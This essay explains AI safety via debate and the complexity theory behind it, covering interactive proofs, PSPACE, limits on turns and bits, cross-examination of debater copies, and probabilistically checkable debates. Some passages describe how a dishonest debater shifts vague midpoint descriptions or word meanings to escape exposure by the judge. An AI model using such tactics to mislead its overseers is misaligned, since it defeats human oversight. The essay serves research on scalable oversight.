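# Human judges with limited time and formal verifiers with none: what a debate can check

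## What a formal verifier may do and what a human judge can do

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method while at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), based on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. An honest debater can keep pointing to the weak spot in a dishonest argument until what remains is small enough for the judge to check.

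The mathematics behind debate is older than the method and comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In that theory, an algorithm called the verifier makes the decision instead of a person. The verifier reads every message without mistakes or fatigue, whereas a person may have only an hour or a day for the question. How much of the theory still holds with a human judge depends on how much work the theorems require of the verifier.

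### One prover, or two opponents

In the simplest formal setting, a single prover argues to a verifier. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with limited computing power. The verifier may toss coins, and at the end it accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The exchange must meet two conditions. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts with probability close to 1. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with more than a small, stated probability, so the verifier needs to trust only its own coin tosses.

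One of their examples shows how a weak party can catch a strong one making a false claim. The prover claims that no square number leaves the remainder y when divided by x, where x and y share no factor. The verifier secretly tosses n coins. For each coin, it picks a random square, multiplies it by y if the coin shows heads, and sends the prover the remainder on division by x. The prover must then say which coins showed heads. If the claim is true, the numbers sent for heads are never remainders of squares, so a prover with unlimited computing power can tell them from the others. If the claim is false, the prover can't distinguish heads from tails and has to guess. Its chance of getting every coin right is 1 in 2^n, which is less than one in a million with twenty coins.

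A debate adds an opponent. In the definition from Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, two debaters with unlimited computing power take turns writing messages, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". The verifier then runs a fixed test on the question and the transcript of their messages to decide the winner. The system works if the "yes" debater can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

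Completeness and soundness carry over to debate, except that soundness now depends on an opponent who finds the lie. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) state that a debater defending a correct claim can always win by honest play, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is incorrect, the opponent can win by honest play with overwhelming probability, whatever the defender does.

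### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking how many primes lie below 2^n. One debater, Alice, states a total. She must then split the range in half and state a count for each part. If the two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. The other debater, Bob, picks a half with a false count, and Alice splits it in the same way. This repeats until a single number is left. The verifier checks the addition at each step and tests the last number for primality.

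For n = 4, the right answer is six, because the primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts for the two halves | Half that Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 to 11 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 8 to 9 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 9 |

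Every sum in the table is correct, but Alice has committed to the claim that 9 is prime, so she loses. If Alice had said six and told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to name. The verifier did four small sums and one test, without counting any primes itself.

The game works because Bob knows where the lie is. If the verifier instead chose the halves by tossing a coin, it would reach the number 9 one time in sixteen, and on every other path Alice's remaining claims would be true. For n = 1,000, the chance of catching the lie would be 1 in 2^1000. Coin tosses can replace the opponent, but only in a more elaborate game. As Drucker recounts, Shamir showed in 1992 that interactive proofs, in which the opponent's moves are purely random, exist for every problem that debates of reasonable length can settle.

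### Polynomial time and PSPACE

We need two definitions to say which problems those are. In complexity theory, the size of a question is the number of symbols needed to write it down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that size, such as its square or fifth power. For the prime count, the size is about n, because writing the number 2^n takes about n binary digits.

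A number can be exponentially larger than its length in binary digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a binary numeral of 60 digits denotes more than the age of the universe in seconds. Going through all the numbers below 2^n one at a time therefore takes time exponential in n, but a method published in 2004 can test any one of them for primality in polynomial time.

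Complexity theorists commonly consider a problem solvable in practice if a computer can solve it in polynomial time. This convention is generous because, as the Encyclopedia acknowledges, it includes algorithms that take n^1000 steps. Such an algorithm would take 2^1000 steps on a question only two symbols long.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The prime count is in PSPACE because an algorithm can go through the numbers in order and keep only the current number and a running total. For n = 1,000, that takes about 2,000 binary digits of memory, plus some room for the primality test, and 2^1000 rounds of work. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is more than 10^150 for n = 1,000. PSPACE also includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit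 on the number of turns, and the simulation of a physical process over exponentially many steps, as long as each state fits in polynomial memory. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, but nobody has proved it.

The central theorem is that debates of polynomial length, with a polynomial-time verifier, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Drucker credits it to a 1976 paper by Chandra and Stockmeyer. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) gave the full account in *Alternation*, which merged that paper with another 1976 conference paper. They wrote about machines whose computations branch, not about debaters. At some branches the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at others only if all of them do. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, describes this as a game in which one player chooses at the first kind of branch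 and the other player at the second.

"Exactly" covers two statements, both with short proofs. The first is that no such debate can decide a problem outside PSPACE. An algorithm can work out who wins if both sides play perfectly by going through all possible transcripts one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory. This takes exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

The second is that every problem in PSPACE has a debate, which uses the halving game again. A machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states, so it either finishes within 2^m steps, for some polynomial m, or repeats a state and runs forever. Alice states what the machine's memory holds at the halfway point, and Bob names the half that contains the error. After m halvings they disagree about a single step, which the verifier checks. The prime count is a special case in which the memory holds the running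 total.

Irving and colleagues, who brought the result into AI safety, state the second half as their first theorem. They call it an analogy. They do not expect machine learning to produce debaters that can solve everything in PSPACE, and they want to put a person where the theorem has an algorithm. They think the argument does suggest that, above some standard of judging, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. They leave it to experiment to determine whether people meet that standard. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) observe that there has been little theory since then on how much human time judging takes, although that time is typically among the most expensive resources involved.

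### A thousand sums by hand

For the prime count, let n be 1,000. The debate then takes about 1,000 halvings, each with a sum of numbers up to 302 digits long, the length of 2^1000 in decimal. If a person needs two seconds for each column of digits, a full-length sum takes about ten minutes, and a thousand of them take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour working days. The counts get shorter as the range narrows, but even if that halved the work, more than 80 hours would remain.

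The next step is the primality test. A common quick check, which is not conclusive, needs about a thousand squarings of a 302-digit number, or roughly 90 million single-digit multiplications. At two seconds each, a person working day and night would need nearly six years. The debaters could also break this test into smaller disputes, but that would make the debate longer.

A laptop can do the thousand sums in well under a second, but no person would finish them. The procedure runs in polynomial time, and its exponent is small. The sums take about n halvings with about n/3 columns each, so the work grows only as n², which most programmers would consider fast.

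These sums, which anyone would do with a calculator, stand in for steps that people do not want to leave to a program, such as checking whether a cited study supports the sentence that cites it. Those steps also take minutes, and a debate can contain any number of them up to the polynomial bound.

### The judge's budget

A judge's budget is the number of minutes, words and separate judgements that a person can give to one claim. Reading speed limits the number of words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, well below the 300 that textbooks had long given as typical. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute.

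But a judge has to do more than read. Brysbaert describes some old tests closer to the judge's task, in which students had to find the one word that spoiled a paragraph. They read texts at primary-school level at about 309 words a minute. On the harder paragraphs of the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. An out-of-place word is a much more obvious flaw than a bad inference, so even 130 is probably too high for judging a technical argument.

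The table lists both speeds. Its last column gives the largest n for which a person could do all the sums of the prime debate in the time allowed, assuming the person takes two seconds per column of digits and skips the final primality test.

| Time | Words at 238 a minute | Words at 130 a minute | Largest n for the prime count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 2,380 | 1,300 | 31 |
| One hour | 14,280 | 7,800 | 77 |
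| Eight-hour day | 114,240 | 62,400 | 218 |

More time helps less than one might hope. A day is eight times as long as an hour, but because the labour grows as n², it takes the judge less than three times as far. If each judgement takes ten minutes, the hour holds six of them and the day forty-eight. (Reading only part of the transcript stretches the budget considerably, and some forms of debate allow the judge to do so.)

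### What else the verifier has

Time is the most obvious difference between the verifier and the judge. The verifier also remembers everything the debaters said, makes no mistakes at any step, and is consistent from the first step to the last. A person could fall short in any one of these respects while doing well in the others.

The judge has little to remember in the prime count debate. At any moment the judge needs only the two ends of the current range and the disputed count, some 900 digits, which fit on a sheet of paper. In other debates, Bob's objection in the last round may depend on something Alice conceded in the first. The verifier retains that concession throughout the debate, but a judge who has forgotten it must go back and find it, and this extra reading counts toward the same word limit.

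Accuracy is harder, because even a good clerk makes mistakes. A thousand full-length sums contain about 300,000 columns of digits. At one slip in every 10,000 columns, the judge would make about thirty, and a single slip can make an honest count look false and lose Alice the debate. In an interactive proof, the verifier errs only through unlucky coin tosses, and Goldwasser and colleagues give the standard remedy, which is to repeat the whole exchange many times and accept the majority result. Three runs of the prime debate would take a person 500 hours. Repetition also relies on fresh coin tosses in every run, whereas a judge who has misunderstood a definition is likely to misunderstand it every time.

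The formal model assumes that the judge's answers stay constant. Li and colleagues, following earlier theoretical work, represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step. The oracle is a mathematical function, so the same question always gets the same answer, whether it comes first or ten-thousandth. There is slight evidence that human readers can at least keep a steady pace. Brysbaert reports that when the psychologist Miles Tinker kept students at the spoiled-paragraph task for half an hour, they averaged 317 words a minute, no slower than in his usual tests of under two minutes. But the texts were easy, and half an hour is a small part of a working day. The bottom row of the table assumes that the pace holds for eight hours, and even a steady reading pace would not show that judgement stays sound.

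## How the length of a debate limits what it can settle

The PSPACE theorem allows a debate to grow to any polynomial length, which can be far more than a judge can follow in a day. Whoever sets the rules can shorten a debate by limiting the turns or the words, but the two limits have different effects. A debate of two turns can still be as long as two books, while one of a thousand turns may contain only a thousand bits, about two lines of text at eight bits per character.

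### Fewer turns

A three-bit game shows that turns matter even when the amount of text stays the same. Alice argues for "yes" and writes two bits, and Bob argues for "no" and writes one. If Alice's first bit is 0, she wins when her second bit differs from Bob's. If it is 1, she wins only when Bob's bit is 0.

In a debate of three turns, Alice writes 0, waits for Bob's bit and then writes the opposite, so she always wins. In a debate of two turns, she has to write both her bits before Bob writes his, so Bob always wins. If her first bit is 0, he copies her second bit, and if her first bit is 1, he writes 1.

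With two turns, Alice needs a message that beats every reply. With three, she needs a message such that, for every reply, she has a second message that wins. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question being debated. Complexity theorists sort problems into levels by the number of these alternations, and the levels together form the polynomial hierarchy. At level zero, the verifier answers alone in polynomial time. Level one includes NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check.

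Debates with a fixed number k of turns decide exactly the problems at the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy, a result that Drucker credits in essence to Stockmeyer and Wrathall. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debates decide all of PSPACE. Most theorists expect each level to contain problems that the level below lacks, but nobody has proved it. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all the higher levels would equal them too.

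Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If the debate stops there, the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. On the third turn, Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska wins. On the fourth, Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so Bali wins again. The later turns supply facts that the judge lacks. Two turns would be enough for a judge who could rank any two destinations correctly without help, since Alice would then lose unless she opened with the best one. Likewise, the verifier in the three-bit game doesn't need the third turn, because it could easily work out Alice's last bit itself. A third turn matters when the winning reply is hard to find but easy to check.

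Extra turns achieve less when there is no opponent. As Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson recount in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (2002), Babai and Moran found a way to halve the number of messages in an interactive proof by making them longer. A single prover limited to a constant number of messages therefore stays close to NP, however large the constant. Nobody knows how to shorten debates in a similar way, and a method for doing so would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

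### Fewer bits

A judge's reading time depends on the number of words, however many turns they fill. *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997) gives the basic theorem about short exchanges. Suppose a prover and a verifier can settle a problem by exchanging at most c bits in total. Then an algorithm that tosses coins can solve the problem without a prover, in time 2^O(c) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the question, where O(c) means at most some constant times c. If c grows only as the logarithm of the question's size, 2^O(c) is itself polynomial, so the prover adds nothing beyond what such an algorithm can do in polynomial time.

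The proof uses a game tree, which contains every possible exchange on one question. The root is the empty exchange, and each possible next message is a branch. Every point in the tree has a value, which is the probability that the verifier will accept if the prover plays perfectly from there on. This value is the average of the branches' values, weighted by the probability of each message, when the verifier sends the next message, and the highest value among the branches when the prover does. The root's value is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false, so an estimate within 0.1 of that value is enough to decide the question.

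An exchange of c bits gives the tree at most 2^(c+1) points, not counting the verifier's coin tosses. But the verifier may toss far more coins than its messages reveal, so the algorithm can't go through every outcome. Goldreich and Håstad draw a random sample of m coin sequences and let the verifier choose only among these. For any fixed prover strategy, the acceptance rate over the sample differs from the true rate by more than 0.1 with probability at most 2e^(−0.02m).

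A strategy is a table listing the prover's next message after every possible exchange, and with c bits there are at most 2^(c·2^c) such tables. If m, the number of sampled coin sequences, is a large enough multiple of c·2^c, the probabilities of a misleading sample add up to less than 1 in 100 over all the tables. For c = 10, about 355,000 coin sequences are enough. The same sample then works for every prover, and the algorithm can compute the value of the reduced tree from its leaves back to the root.

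Goldreich and Håstad see little hope of a bound much better than exponential in c. For any problem in NP, the prover can send the proof, so a much faster general method would solve all these problems in time far less than exponential in the length of their proofs.

Their theorem concerns a single prover. A debate whose verifier tosses no coins has a simpler bound. A transcript of c bits can take 2^c forms, and an algorithm can run the verifier on each, record the winner and work backwards. Where Alice writes next, she wins if at least one continuation wins for her, and where Bob writes next, she wins only if every continuation does. The result at the start of the debate is the answer, and the search takes 2^c runs of the verifier plus some bookkeeping.

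For the three-bit game, that means eight runs:

| Alice's first bit | Bob's bit | Winner if Alice ends with 0 | Winner if Alice ends with 1 | Winner if Alice chooses well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bob | Alice | Alice |
| 0 | 1 | Alice | Bob | Alice |
| 1 | 0 | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | Bob | Bob | Bob |

After opening with 0, Alice wins whatever Bob writes, so the answer is "yes".

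A transcript of 40 bits requires 2^40 runs, or about 10^12. At a microsecond per run, one processor core would finish in 13 days and a thousand cores in 18 minutes, so anyone with such a machine could do without the debaters. (With a single prover and a verifier that tosses coins, the sampling raises the count to as much as 10^27.)

That argument assumes the verifier is a program. If a person took ten minutes to give each verdict, the same search would last about 21 million years. A 40-bit debate could therefore save a human judge a great deal of work, unless a program could predict the judge's verdicts.

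For debates in ordinary prose, the bound hardly matters. A transcript of 2,000 words has about 12,000 characters and takes eight or nine minutes to read at 238 words a minute. Even if each character carried only one bit, the search would need 2^12,000 runs, more than 10^3,600, and the bound excludes only problems that take longer than that. Counting the primes below 2^1000 one at a time would need only about 10^301 rounds, which is already more than any computer will ever complete. The bound counts the bits that the debaters write, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a verifier may need to read very few of them.

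### A prover who sends little

Goldreich and Håstad obtain a weaker bound when they limit only the prover's bits, because even one bit from the prover can help settle a problem for which nobody has a fast algorithm. In Goldwasser and colleagues' game about remainders of squares, for example, the prover answers each coin toss with one bit, although the verifier's number may be hundreds of digits long. When only the prover's bits are limited, Goldreich and Håstad's algorithm needs access to a solver for NP problems, unless the verifier reveals its coin tosses to the prover.

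This left open whether such terse provers could settle NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, such as whether any timetable satisfies a long list of constraints. Goldreich and colleagues gave the first evidence that they could not. They show that if a prover can establish "yes" answers by sending b bits, another prover can establish the "no" answers in a similar number of rounds, though the work required grows exponentially with b. For timetables, this would mean proving that none works, and nobody knows a short way to do that. If a logarithmic number of bits in a constant number of rounds were enough for NP-complete problems, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. A prover who wants to show that a timetable exists therefore probably can't do much better than send the timetable.

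These results require soundness against provers with unlimited computing power. Kilian showed in 1992 that without this requirement, the total communication for any problem in NP can grow only as a power of the logarithm of the question's size. His method uses a hash function, which condenses a long text into a short fingerprint, and assumes that no prover has the computing power to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The prover sends the fingerprint of a long, specially encoded proof and then reveals only the few places that the verifier asks to see. It can't change the proof after sending the fingerprint, because the changed proof would have a different one.

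AI debaters have limited computing power, so Kilian's assumption is reasonable for them. But his method needs a proof in which a program can check every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper that treats human judgement as a black box, raises this objection to a related proof system. The encoding must use the inner workings of each step, which a black box does not expose.

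### A memory too large to describe

The proof of the PSPACE theorem showed that searching through all transcripts needs very little memory. This leads to a limit that does affect human judges. A computation's state is everything its memory holds at one moment. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their research at OpenAI in late 2019, states that debate can't solve arbitrary problems whose state is larger than the transcript the judge sees.

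At eight bits per character, a transcript of 2,000 words holds 96,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds more than a million times as much. If a problem really needs that much memory, no debate of 2,000 words with a similarly small verifier can settle it, however capable the debaters are. (Some programs that fill a large memory could do the same work more slowly in a small one, so the memory a program uses may overstate what the problem needs.)

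In the halving game, the verifier's time goes to reading the midpoint states that Alice has to write out. For a computation with T steps and a state of size S, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives a verifier time that grows as S log T. Doubling the number of steps adds one round, while doubling the size of the state doubles the reading in every round.

A computation of a million steps takes about twenty halvings. If its state fits on a page of 300 words, the judge reads 6,000 words of midpoints, which takes 25 minutes at 238 words a minute. If the state fills a book of 100,000 words, the judge reads two million words, which takes 140 hours.

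Debaters who can't state the midpoint in full have to summarise it. Barnes and colleagues gave their debaters 250 characters for a claim and its supporting arguments, and wanted judges to read and decide a debate within ten minutes. They illustrate the resulting problem with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that performs one simple operation at a time on a tape. The machine runs for 2^n steps, and its state is too large for the judge to read.

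The dishonest debater names a false final state C and describes a midpoint state B. In this analysis, exactly one midpoint state follows from the starting state A, exactly one leads to C, and the two differ in at least one bit. The honest debater can still handle this first claim by asking for the value in B of a bit where the two states differ. If the answer matches the state that follows from A, the error must be in the second half, and if it matches the state that leads to C, the error is in the first half.

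A round or two later, the dishonest debater is describing a shorter stretch that begins in state X, passes through Y and ends in Z, and all three descriptions are now vague. If the state has a million bits and a description has 10,000, an average description fits 2^990,000 different states. Exponentially many readings of Y may follow from some reading of X, and exponentially many others may lead to some reading of Z, even though no single reading does both. Whichever half the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater adopts a reading that makes that half correct. No polynomial number of questions is enough to expose the dishonest debater.

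The same thing happened in their physics debates. One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that does not make the water spill. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. The judge can't just rule against anyone who is vague, because with so little space the honest debater has to be vague too.

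### Questioning earlier copies

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, for example just after it made a certain claim. The copy has no record of what happened later, so it can't adapt its answer to the latest challenge. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each. A debater may ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who doesn't have to read the rest.

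In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice and air or only to the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "both", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower.

For the Turing machine, the honest debater can question a copy of the dishonest debater, taken at the start of the debate, about any bit of the state at any moment. If the copy favours one answer for each bit, those answers define a complete history of the computation, as though the dishonest debater had published every state in advance. That history contains a wrong step, and the honest debater steers the halving towards it. The last dispute involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater stands by the original answers, the judge can see that the step is wrong.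 If it changes one, the honest debater shows the judge the copy's earlier answer. Answering at random doesn't help the copy, because ten random answers about one bit have only a 1 in 512 chance of all agreeing.

According to Barnes and colleagues, this raises the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time. NEXP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. One example is whether a map with 2^1000 regions can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, where a short formula says which regions share a border. A full colouring would be too long to write down. But if separate copies of Alice each give the colour of one region without knowing what the others were asked, their answers have to come from one fixed colouring. Bob then only needs to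 find two neighbours with the same colour. Nobody has proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though most theorists believe it is.

Older theorems about games support the claim. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied games in which a verifier passes messages between two players and may hide some of them. Feigenbaum (1998) reports in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* that such games decide exactly NEXP if the player arguing for "yes" forgets earlier rounds and the opponent does not. If both players remember everything they have seen, then even with hidden messages, games with polynomially many rounds decide only the problems solvable in exponential time, a class that lies between PSPACE and NEXP. Barnes and colleagues let each debater question copies of the other, which is closer to a game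 in which both players forget. Feigenbaum reports an almost exact characterisation for that case.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* derives a result that is more useful for a judge with little time, for computations short enough for a debater to write out in full. If the debaters and the verifier can question copies of the debaters that do not communicate, and the verifier may read only parts of the transcript, the size of the state no longer affects the verifier's time, so the judge would not have to read the book in the example of the book-sized state. One debater writes out every step, the other names a wrong one, and the verifier checks only that step. The paper calls the questioning of copies "cross-examination", as do Barnes and colleagues, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the word for the single-step challenge. Copies of a language model are easy to obtain, since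 one can run the model again or delete earlier messages of the debate from the text it receives.

All these results assume that the debaters play optimally. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post that ranks supervision methods by the problems they can handle in theory, cautions that a problem's membership in a class guarantees a correct answer only under optimal play. Membership does not mean that a person could verify the answer.

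Questioning copies also requires the honest debater to know how the opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume it does, because both debaters are copies of the same system and should know the same things. That is not certain, since each debater might spend its effort on its own case. The assumption also creates a problem, because a dishonest debater wants its copies to agree with each other but be unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same system. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where a team loses if its members choose different moves and the teams have no secret way to coordinate. They think the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, and worry that training debaters this way could be unstable.

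## How little of a debate a verifier needs to read

A verifier can check a long debate quickly if it can skip most of it. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) introduces this idea with a voter who has time to hear only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates agree on the right format, the voter can listen to a few randomly chosen snippets and be nearly certain who won.

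In the formal version, the verifier reads the whole question and tosses coins to choose which bits of the transcript to read. Every problem in PSPACE has such a debate, of polynomial length, in which the verifier tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits, where n is the size of the question. (Logarithms here are to base 2, so log n is about 20 when n is a million.)

If the answer is "yes" and the "yes" debater plays well, the verifier always accepts. If the answer is "no" and the "no" debater plays well, the verifier wrongly accepts at most half the time. Repeating the check twenty times on the same transcript, with fresh coin tosses each time, reduces the chance of a mistake to less than one in a million, and the amount the verifier reads is still constant. In a variant, the verifier can also answer "don't know". It does so less than half the time and never names the wrong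 winner.

### Four moves out of thousands

The proof starts from a game that is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Two debaters take turns setting the variables of a long logical formula to true or false, and the "yes" debater wins if the formula comes out true. A verifier that reads only a few moves can't tell whether a debater has changed an earlier answer or misreported one of the opponent's. Condon and colleagues therefore make each debater restate, in every move, all the answers it has given to the opponent's choices, so an honest debater's later moves always contain its earlier ones.

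The verifier reads the last two moves. If they settle every variable between them, it evaluates the formula. If they don't, one of the debaters has stalled, and the verifier compares the last two moves with an earlier pair of neighbouring moves picked at random. With n variables and g moves, there are (g − 3)/2 such pairs, and a cheating "yes" debater can make at most n − 1 of them look right. In a debate of 20,003 moves about 100 variables, at most 99 of the 10,000 pairs look right, so the verifier misses the cheating less than 1% of the time.

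### Making a lie show almost everywhere

Four moves can still contain many bits, and a lie may change just one of those bits. A verifier that reads five random bits of a million misses a single wrong bit 99.9995% of the time. So the debaters have to write their moves in an error-correcting code, which encodes any two different messages as strings that differ in a large share of their positions.

Condon and colleagues combine two codes. One goes through every selection of the message's bits and records a 1 if the selection contains an odd number of ones, and a 0 otherwise. The messages 101 and 100 differ in one bit, but their encodings, 01011010 and 00001111, differ in four places out of eight. The encodings of any two different messages of equal length differ in exactly half their places, so a debater who wants to change one bit of a move has to change half of the encoded text. On its own,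 this code would turn a 100-bit message into 2^100 bits, so they first spread the message out with a code based on polynomials, then apply this one only to short pieces of the result.

The code makes errors common, but the verifier still has to recognise one. So the "yes" debater adds a last move, a proof that either the original verifier would have accepted the decoded debate or the opponent encoded a move badly. The proof's format comes from the PCP theorem, which Arora and colleagues published in 1992. They showed that any proof a polynomial-time verifier can check has a longer version that a randomised verifier can check by reading only a constant number of bits.

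Restating and encoding make the debate much longer. Drucker estimates that, even with the best later proof formats, this approach makes the transcript's length grow at least as the cube of the size of the original verifier's circuit. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. For a circuit with s gates, Drucker's own construction produces a transcript of about s bits times a fixed power of log s. With a million gates, the cube would be 10^18 bits, whereas his transcript would have about a million bits times a fixed power of 20.

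The saving comes from codes for two-way conversation, which Schulman invented so that two parties could finish an exchange even if an adversary corrupted a fixed share of the bits they sent. Drucker has the debaters use such a code instead of restating everything, and adds a short side debate about whether they followed it. When the answer is "no", the "no" debater can then ensure that the transcript differs in a constant fraction of places from every transcript that would win for "yes".

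A person reading prose can't use these codes directly. One bit of an encoded move might record whether bits 3, 17 and 40 of the original contain an odd number of ones, which tells a reader nothing useful until a program combines it with other bits. An argument in words would need a form of writing where one false statement affects most of the paragraphs. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda lists as an open problem whether theorems like those on error correction in computing can be found for natural language.

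### The single-step challenge

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use no codes or coin tosses. They consider a function f that assigns "yes" or "no" to every n-bit question. Its debate query complexity is the smallest number ℓ for which some debate lets a verifier decide f correctly by reading at most ℓ bits of the question and transcript combined. The verifier can choose each bit based on those it has already read. The debaters see the whole question, and the transcript can have any length.

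Their main tool is the single-step challenge. Suppose a circuit computes f. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier checks that gate and ignores the rest. If Alice's answer is false, Bob can always find such a gate, because a list in which every gate followed from its inputs would end in the true answer. (If Alice's own list ends in the opposite of what she claims, Bob names the last gate.)

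For example, a circuit of four gates can compute whether at least two of three bits are 1. Suppose the bits are 1, 0 and 0, and Alice says "yes".

| Gate | What it computes | True output | Alice's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First bit AND second bit | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | First bit OR second bit | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Gate 2 AND third bit | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Gate 1 OR gate 3 | 0 | 1 |

Alice's output for gate 4 is wrong, but it follows from what she wrote for gates 1 and 3. Bob names gate 3. The verifier reads two bits to learn which gate he means, then Alice's outputs for gates 3 and 2, and then the third bit of the question. Alice wrote 1 for gate 3, but 1 AND 0 is 0, so she loses. The verifier has read five bits, one of them from the question.

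If a circuit of s gates computes f, the verifier reads log s bits to identify a gate and three more to check it, so the debate query complexity of f is at most log s + 3. For a million gates the verifier reads 23 bits, since 20 bits are enough to number every gate (2^20 is 1,048,576), and doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

For some circuits, the transcript can be much shorter. The debaters start at the last gate and work back towards the question, taking turns to choose which input to follow. The verifier reads their route and the one bit of the question where it ends. The number of bits it reads is at most one more than the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on its longest path. A million gates arranged in a balanced tree have a depth of 20, so the debaters write 20 bits instead of a million, and the verifier reads 21. If the gates formed a single chain, the route could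 be a million bits long, and the verifier would read far fewer bits with the single-step challenge.

### From one circuit to all of PSPACE

Many problems in PSPACE probably have no circuit of reasonable size, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the challenge to the verifier's work instead of to the problem. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step the ordinary verifier would take to decide it, and Bob names a wrong step. The ordinary verifier runs in polynomial time, so its circuit has at most n^c gates for some fixed c, and the new verifier needs at most c log n + 3 queries. In the debate about the number of primes below 2^1000, the ordinary verifier only does the sums and one quick primality test, though even these would take a person years. A circuit for that work would have tens of billions of gates, so about 40 queries would be enough.

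Their main theorem is that the functions with a debate query complexity of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with advice, a text of polynomial length that may depend on the size of the question but not on the question itself. A printed table of logarithms is advice in this sense, since the same table serves for every calculation up to a certain size. The class includes advice because the definition of debate query complexity allows a different verifier for each size of question and doesn't require a single program that can produce them all.

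The other half of the theorem is that a verifier making O(log n) queries can decide only problems in PSPACE/poly. The verifier's first query is always to the same place. The second can be to either of two places, depending on the first answer, the third to any of four, and so on. With ℓ queries, the verifier can therefore reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 places. If ℓ = a log n for some constant a, this is fewer than n^a. A table of where to look after each sequence of answers then has polynomial length and can serve as the advice.

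The debate must also have polynomial length, but the definition sets no limit. A lemma provides one by showing that a verifier making ℓ queries never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds. A round that the verifier can't reach has no direct effect on the verdict, but a debater's later moves might depend on what the opponent wrote in it. If the round is removed, the honest debater imagines an arbitrary reply and continues as though the opponent had given it. The honest strategy wins against every reply, so it also wins against the imagined one. The limit is 1,024 rounds for 10 queries and about 8.4 million for 23.

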